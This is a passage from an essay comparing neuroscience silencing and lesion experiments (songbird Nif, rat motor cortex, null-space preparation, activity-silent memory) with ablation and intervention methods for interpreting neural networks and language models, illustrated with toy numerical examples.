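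Biologists have trouble removing a part cleanly. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (2022) describes a trade-off that affects every method of silencing brain tissue. If the method misses some of the target area, the tissue it missed may be enough to support the behaviour, and the area will look less important than it is. If the method spreads into neighbouring areas, the target will look more important than it is. By contrast, an experimenter who sets one activation in a network changes only that activation and whatever depends on it.

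Outsiders usually can't inspect the weights of a commercial model, so they may have to repeat an experiment on a different one, as Nanda's team did with Qwen. But even complete access isn't enough to determine which states to include in an explanation. Méloux and colleagues could test every part of their small XOR network and still found many circuits that gave the right answers.

Precisely removing a component does not by itself show what the component does. *On the nature of explanations offered by network science* (Bassett and Bertolero, 2019) illustrates this with a dirt bike. If the chain breaks, the rear wheel stops turning, but the chain only transmits the force and does not generate it. The paper recommends combining removal with evidence about how the parts vary together, such as whether the wheel turns faster when the chain does. Similarly, an attention head whose removal ruins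 an answer may only pass on what an earlier layer computed.

### When silencing an area does more than losing it

An intervention can affect the intended part of a system and still mislead researchers about what that part does. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart, to get water. Each rat learned its own precise sequence of movements. Earlier work had shown that rats keep this skill after losing motor cortex, a brain area involved in controlling movement. Yet when the researchers temporarily silenced a small part of motor cortex in five rats with the drug muscimol, the rats performed much worse and their paw movements became disordered. The researchers later destroyed motor cortex in one of these rats, and its skill was intact when they tested it ten days afterwards.

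The same pattern appeared in zebra finches. A brain area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, the area neuroscientists believe generates the timing of the song. Five birds that had lost Nif sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days after surgery. Five other birds, whose Nif was temporarily silenced with a drug, usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds or of adults without HVC. Injecting the drug slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, didn't affect the song, so the effect wasn't caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

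Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC, to see what happens in the first two days. They analysed the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif. HVC's activity dropped immediately, and its activity outside singing recovered over several hours. The song was back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during singing was back to normal by the third.

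Relearning can't explain the recovery. The birds that lost Nif on both sides hadn't sung before their first normal songs, and the rats hadn't practised either. A better explanation is homeostasis, in which neurons adjust themselves to keep their activity near its usual level. The researchers simulated HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons sets off the next. Here is the idea with made-up numbers for one neuron, which fires if its total input reaches its threshold:

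| | Input from the chain | Input from Nif | Threshold | Does it fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 8 | 4 | 10 | yes |
| Just after the loss | 8 | 0 | 10 | no |
| Days later | 8 | 0 | 7 | yes |

The simulation predicted that songs would slow down and end early more often until the neurons adjusted. Both happened in the birds, though Otchy and colleagues can't rule out other mechanisms.

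They call a circuit *permissive* for a behaviour if the behaviour needs the circuit's activity at that moment but gets no essential information from it. A circuit is *instructive* if it contributes information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Nif and motor cortex seem to be permissive for the behaviours in these experiments.

Researchers can test this distinction more directly in a network. Silencing Nif resembles zero ablation, which removes both the information in a signal and the general drive it provides. Mean ablation keeps the drive. If we could hold Nif's input at its average, 4 in this example, the neuron would still fire. A song that survived this replacement but not silencing would depend on Nif's drive and not on the information in its signal. Neuroscientists can't easily make that substitution, but in a network it is as easy as inserting zeros.

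### Recovery over days and compensation within a run

HVC recovered because its neurons changed, whereas a network with fixed weights doesn't change between runs. If we remove an attention head and run the same prompt a thousand times, the last run will match the first, apart from rounding differences. Self-repair happens within a single run, when later layers respond to the altered residual stream using the same weights as before.

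Normal behaviour after a loss therefore supports different conclusions in networks and animals. In a network, whatever compensated was already available before the experiment, and we can look for it by removing more parts. In an animal tested a week later, the compensation may have developed after the loss and played no part in the original behaviour. As *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* notes, recovery may mean that the lost area was never directly involved, or that another area took over.

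Removing two areas can help distinguish these possibilities. *Methods matter* gives the example of rapid eye movements in primates. Stimulating either the frontal eye field, in the cortex, or the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, produces these movements. An animal has only temporary difficulty making them after losing one area, but lasting difficulty after losing both. This resembles the toy network with a backup, whose output fell to 0 only when we removed both a and d. But the animal's temporary difficulty suggests that the remaining area needs time to adjust.

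A behaviour can recover even when the neural activity behind it does not fully return. Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023), in *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, permanently silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a circuit that zebra finches need for singing. The song was badly disturbed for about two months and then recovered, but the circuit's activity recovered only partly. A neuroscientist who studied only the recovered birds could describe their mechanism correctly and still be wrong about how they produced the song before the neurons were silenced.

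Ablation in a network resembles temporary silencing more than permanent loss, since later layers have no chance to adapt to the missing input. We should therefore treat a large effect from zero ablation with some of the same suspicion that Otchy and colleagues raise about silencing. We could let the network adapt by training it further without the part, but then we would measure what it can learn to do without the part rather than what the part did before.

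### Activity that cancels before it reaches the muscles

A monkey that has to wait before reaching for a target shows activity in motor cortex long before it moves. Motor cortex helps to drive the muscles, yet the arm stays still during the wait. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, found that the changes in activity during this period cancel out in their combined effect on the muscles.

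Suppose the muscles respond to a weighted sum of the neurons' activity:

m = Wn

Here n lists the neurons' activity, W contains the weights and m is the drive to the muscles. A change Δn is *output-null* if WΔn = 0 and *output-potent* if it changes m. With many neurons and few muscles, changes in the neurons' activity can cancel in many ways.

Two neurons and one muscle are enough to show how cancelling activity can still matter. Let the muscle respond to n₁ + n₂, and let both neurons rest at 10. Preparing one reach moves them to 13 and 7, and preparing another moves them to 7 and 13. When the signal to move arrives, suppose the circuit adds the difference n₁ − n₂ to the first neuron:

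| What the monkey prepares | Neurons while waiting | Muscle drive while waiting | Muscle drive after the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, 10 | 20 | 20 |
| First reach | 13, 7 | 20 | 26 |
| Second reach | 7, 13 | 20 | 14 |

If we reset both neurons to 10 during the wait, the muscle doesn't react. But after the signal its drive stays at 20, so the prepared reach doesn't happen. Someone who measured the effect only during the wait would wrongly dismiss the preparatory state. Direct logit attribution can lead to the same mistake in a language model, because it counts only direct effects.

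Preparation can also be very brief. *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* (2018) compared reaches after a delay with reaches that monkeys started themselves and with fast, nearly automatic ones. For each reach direction, a similar preparatory state preceded movement in all three cases, but in the fast reaches it led the movement-related activity by only a few tens of milliseconds. This supports the idea that the state sets the starting conditions for the movement. However, the evidence comes from recordings, so it doesn't establish that the state causes the movement.

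Activity whose effects on the muscles cancel out does not always have a later use. In the model from *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* (2021), preparation has to control only the patterns of activity that will affect the coming movement, and the rest can vary freely. So activity that doesn't move the muscles now may shape the next movement or contribute nothing, and we can tell which only by following its effects forward in time.

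The stillness also has other possible explanations. In *Cortical activity in the null space*, a commentary on the original paper, Lebedev (2017) objects that the model appears to contradict some earlier results. He describes the standard explanation, in which preparatory activity is a version of movement activity too weak to move the muscles. *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* (2020) adds that different motor systems may prevent premature movement in different ways. For rapid eye movements, a switch in the brainstem blocks the output until it is time to move.

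An intervention could, in principle, distinguish these explanations. In the two-neuron example, doubling the preparatory change gives 16 and 4, which still add up to 20. If preparation were only a weak movement signal, making it stronger should eventually move the arm, whereas with a closed switch the arm should stay still until the switch opens, however strong the signal.

We can read W directly from a language model's weights, but neuroscientists have to estimate it. For example, *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* (2024) looked for the combinations of activity that best matched activity in the brain areas that drive licking. If the estimate is wrong, activity that affects the muscles may seem to cancel.

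Cancelling may have other benefits. Hennig and colleagues use *neural redundancy* to mean that different patterns in one population of neurons produce the same activity in the next. They suggest that, besides allowing preparation without movement, redundancy may keep a computation stable while the activity of individual neurons changes. Some variation between runs would then be harmless, so a state's failure to repeat exactly is no reason to exclude it from an explanation.

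### Memory without continuous firing

Neuroscientists also disagree about whether neurons must keep firing to hold a memory. Working memory holds information for a few seconds, such as the location of a light that has just gone out. Since the 1970s, the main explanation has been that certain neurons keep firing until the memory is no longer needed. *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory* (2024) describes the alternative, "activity-silent" models, in which the cue (here, the light) temporarily changes the strength of some synapses. These changes can store the information without continuous firing.

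Suppose a cue raises the strength of one synapse from 1 to 1.5, and the neurons then fall silent. If a signal of 10 arrives a second later, the response is 15 at the changed synapse and 10 at the others. Someone who recorded only the neurons' firing during the silence would find no trace of the cue, although the brain still had the information.

As evidence that continuous firing maintains working memory, *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* (2025) reports that animals make more errors on trials with weaker activity during the delay. This is better evidence than decoding the memory from the neurons, but it doesn't come from an intervention, so something else, such as a lapse of attention, could separately reduce the firing and cause the error. In contrast, *Sustained alpha oscillations serve attentional prioritization in working memory, not maintenance* (2026)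 notes that experiments have not consistently found continuous activity, and that simulations can maintain memories through short-term changes in synapses. These simulations show that the synaptic mechanism could work, but not that brains use it.

Neural firing and changed synapses could also maintain a memory together. Briefly silencing the neurons might then not erase the memory, because the changed synapses could restore the firing. The result would seem to prove that the firing was irrelevant, even though it had carried the memory until the experimenter stopped it.

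Cached keys and values in a language model resemble a silent memory. They have no effect at a later token until a query reads them, and before then the residual stream at that token may contain no sign of them. But researchers can record and replace the whole cache, so a silent memory is much easier to find in a language model than in a brain.

The division between weights and activations doesn't fully apply to the brain. An ordinary language model's weights stay fixed during a run. The brain's nearest equivalent to a weight is the strength of a synapse, which can change for a few seconds to store one piece of information.

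### Temporary coalitions of brain regions

The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argues that most brain regions each contribute to many different tasks. The regions involved in a task form a temporary group, which may separate when the task is over. If he is right, identifying the mechanism of a task requires knowing which regions were working together at the time, as well as their permanent functions.

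Such a coalition can be brief, but it can form again whenever the task recurs, unlike a one-off event such as the accident that killed Barthes. It is hard to study because the physical connections between regions hardly change while it forms.

Network neuroscience, which represents the brain as nodes and connections, therefore uses two kinds of connection. As Bassett and Bertolero explain, a connection can be a physical link or a statistical one, such as a correlation between two regions' activity over time. Only the statistical links can show a coalition that lasts a few seconds. Researchers group strongly linked regions into modules, and measure how evenly a region's links are spread across them. A common formula for this *participation coefficient* is

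P = 1 − Σ (k_s / k)²

Here k is the region's total number of links and k_s is its number of links to module s. A region with all ten of its links in one module scores 0, and a region with five links to each of two modules scores 0.5. High-scoring regions, called connector hubs, may help coordinate the modules. But two regions can be active together because a third drives both, so a correlation doesn't show that they exchange information.

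Transformers form temporary connections too, because how much information each attention head takes from each token changes from run to run. We can record these attention proportions exactly, but a head may attend strongly to a token without affecting the answer, so we still have to intervene to find out whether the information mattered. Neuroscientists face much the same problem, except that they must first estimate the temporary connections.

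### Fixed points and passing trajectories

The two fields are closest in their study of recurrent networks, which update one state again and again. Neuroscientists also use artificial recurrent networks to develop hypotheses about the brain. The update has the form

h_(t+1) = F(h_t)

where h is the state and F is the rule that updates it. A *fixed point* is a state h* that the rule leaves unchanged, so F(h*) = h*. Researchers can look for one by searching for states where ‖F(h) − h‖² is as small as possible. They then ask what happens to a small deviation d from the fixed point, which changes roughly as

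d_(t+1) ≈ J d_t

J is the matrix of derivatives of F at the fixed point. In one dimension, J = ½ means that a deviation halves at every step, so it soon becomes negligible. If J = 1, the deviation persists and can serve as a memory.

Some computations happen on the way past a fixed point and never settle there. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers (p, q), the rule turns it into (−q, p), and the muscles respond only to q:

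| Starting state | Muscle drive at successive steps |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0, 2, 0, −2, 0 |

Neither starting state immediately affects the muscles, but the second leads to a movement twice as large. The state then changes at every step, and each state determines the next.

Activity in motor cortex seems to work in a similar way. *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* (2019), a review of work on monkeys, describes how activity in part of the premotor cortex rotates during a reach. The size and timing of the rotation depend on the preparatory state, and a simple linear model can reproduce the pattern. The review says this only suggests that the brain circuit itself follows a simple linear rule.

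An explanation of this kind gives the starting state and the rule, from which the intermediate states follow, rather than treating each passing state as a separate part. We can still test those states by intervention. Changing the state from (0, 1) to (0, 2) partway through doubles everything that follows. Near a fixed point with J = ½, the same change would fade within a few steps, as the early changes did in the looped toy network. How long an effect lasts therefore depends on the rule as well as the state. We know F exactly in an artificial network but have to infer it from recordings for a brain.

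### What gives a part its function

Biologists often explain a part's function by its history. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make sounds, because pumping helped ancestors with hearts survive. Development and learning then shape the parts of each individual. A network's parts get their roles from training, and Kästner and Crook note that programmers usually don't anticipate these roles.

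Training differs from evolution in how it assigns credit. Natural selection acts mainly on whole organisms, whereas the standard training method adjusts each weight according to its own effect on the error:

change in w = −η ∂L/∂w

Here L is the error, w is a weight and η sets the size of the step. Training with this rule can preserve states that have no use, as evolution can preserve by-products. In the original toy network, the weight that writes c = 3x has no effect on the output, so its derivative is 0 and the rule would leave it at 3. Many training methods also shrink weights slightly at every step, which would gradually remove it.

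A system may also need a part to learn a skill but not to perform it later. Otchy and colleagues report that rats need motor cortex to learn the lever task but not to perform it once learned. Kshirsagar similarly proposed that the chess model's continuous thoughts may have helped mainly during training. An explanation of how the skill arose has to include such a part, even though an explanation of how the system performs now may leave it out.

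Rabiza treats networks as *teleofunctional* mechanisms, which are mechanisms we define by their purposes. Knowing a network's purpose helps us say when it has malfunctioned, since a network that gives a wrong answer is still computing what its weights determine. To decide whether a state contributed to that answer, we only need to know what the state caused in that run, whether training produced it for that role or by accident.

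### Does the physical detail matter?

Some philosophers doubt that networks are mechanisms. As Rabiza reports, a strict mechanist holds that a complete explanation must describe all the relevant parts and operations, including their physical structure, without gaps or placeholders. Descriptions of neural networks usually omit all of this. A "neuron" in a network is a number that the hardware calculates and stores, perhaps in a different place each time, rather than a particular object in the computer.

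Rabiza replies that computation is *medium-independent*. Electronic, mechanical or magnetic parts can all perform the same computation, as long as they can reliably distinguish its states and are organised in the right way. A description of the computation still limits which physical systems are possible, because not every system can carry it out. He therefore accepts the label *mechanism sketch*, which Piccinini and Craver use for an explanation that deliberately leaves out some structural detail. He also says that researchers often don't need this detail to evaluate or improve an AI system.

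The strict mechanist can answer that a useful sketch is still incomplete. It is incomplete as a description of the physical computer, but not necessarily as an explanation of the network's behaviour. To explain why the toy network doubles its input, we have to say that step 2 reads a, but not which voltage represented a, because another voltage that did the same job would lead to the same output. By contrast, an explanation of GPT-2 small that left out how the name movers come to attend to "Mary" rather than "John" would omit part of what produced the answer.

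Interventions also connect the abstract description to the machine. When an experimenter sets an activation to zero, the program changes physical states in the computer, and the output changes as a result. If the same intervention has the same effect on different hardware, this is evidence that the hardware details the description omits don't matter for that behaviour.

Hardware details sometimes matter. Rabiza acknowledges that his approach usually misses the effects of running software on particular hardware, such as rounding differences that can make a model output "large" instead of "big".

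Biologists can leave out physical detail too, but they can't assume as readily that the physical medium doesn't matter. A drug such as muscimol works because neurons have particular receptors, and a song can recover because neurons regulate their own activity. These facts belong in explanations of how the animal responds to the drug or the loss. We need them to explain ordinary singing only if they affect it under ordinary conditions, which biologists have to find out by experiment.

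### What better instruments would change

Some differences between explanations of networks and explanations of brains arise because researchers have better access to networks. If neuroscientists could record every neuron and synapse, set each one exactly, and return a brain to an earlier state, they could repeat a trial with one change, as researchers do with networks. They could replace Nif's signals with their average and see whether the bird still sang, or erase the synaptic changes that follow a cue without altering the firing. They would also know how motor cortex drives the muscles, which is now uncertain.

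A brain would keep changing itself whatever instruments were used to study it. If neuroscientists copied a finch's brain exactly and removed Nif from one copy, the two would go on diverging for days, and an experiment on the first evening could give a different result from the same experiment a week later. Any account of how losing Nif affects the song would therefore have to specify the time since the loss. In a network with fixed weights, the time between removing a component and running the experiment makes no difference. This difference in principle depends on whether a system adapts during use, not on whether it is living or artificial. A network that kept updating its weights while people used it would raise the same problem.

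The role of the physical medium is also a difference in principle, because a chemical process that the behaviour depends on stays relevant however well we record it. The history that gave a part its function is another such difference, although it doesn't determine whether the part is active in the mechanism now.

Even with perfect instruments, neuroscientists would face problems that network researchers already have. They would still have to choose what to hold fixed when they removed a part, and whether to count two signals that cancel each other separately or as a pair. If they could control every neuron, there would be far more combinations of neurons than they could ever test.
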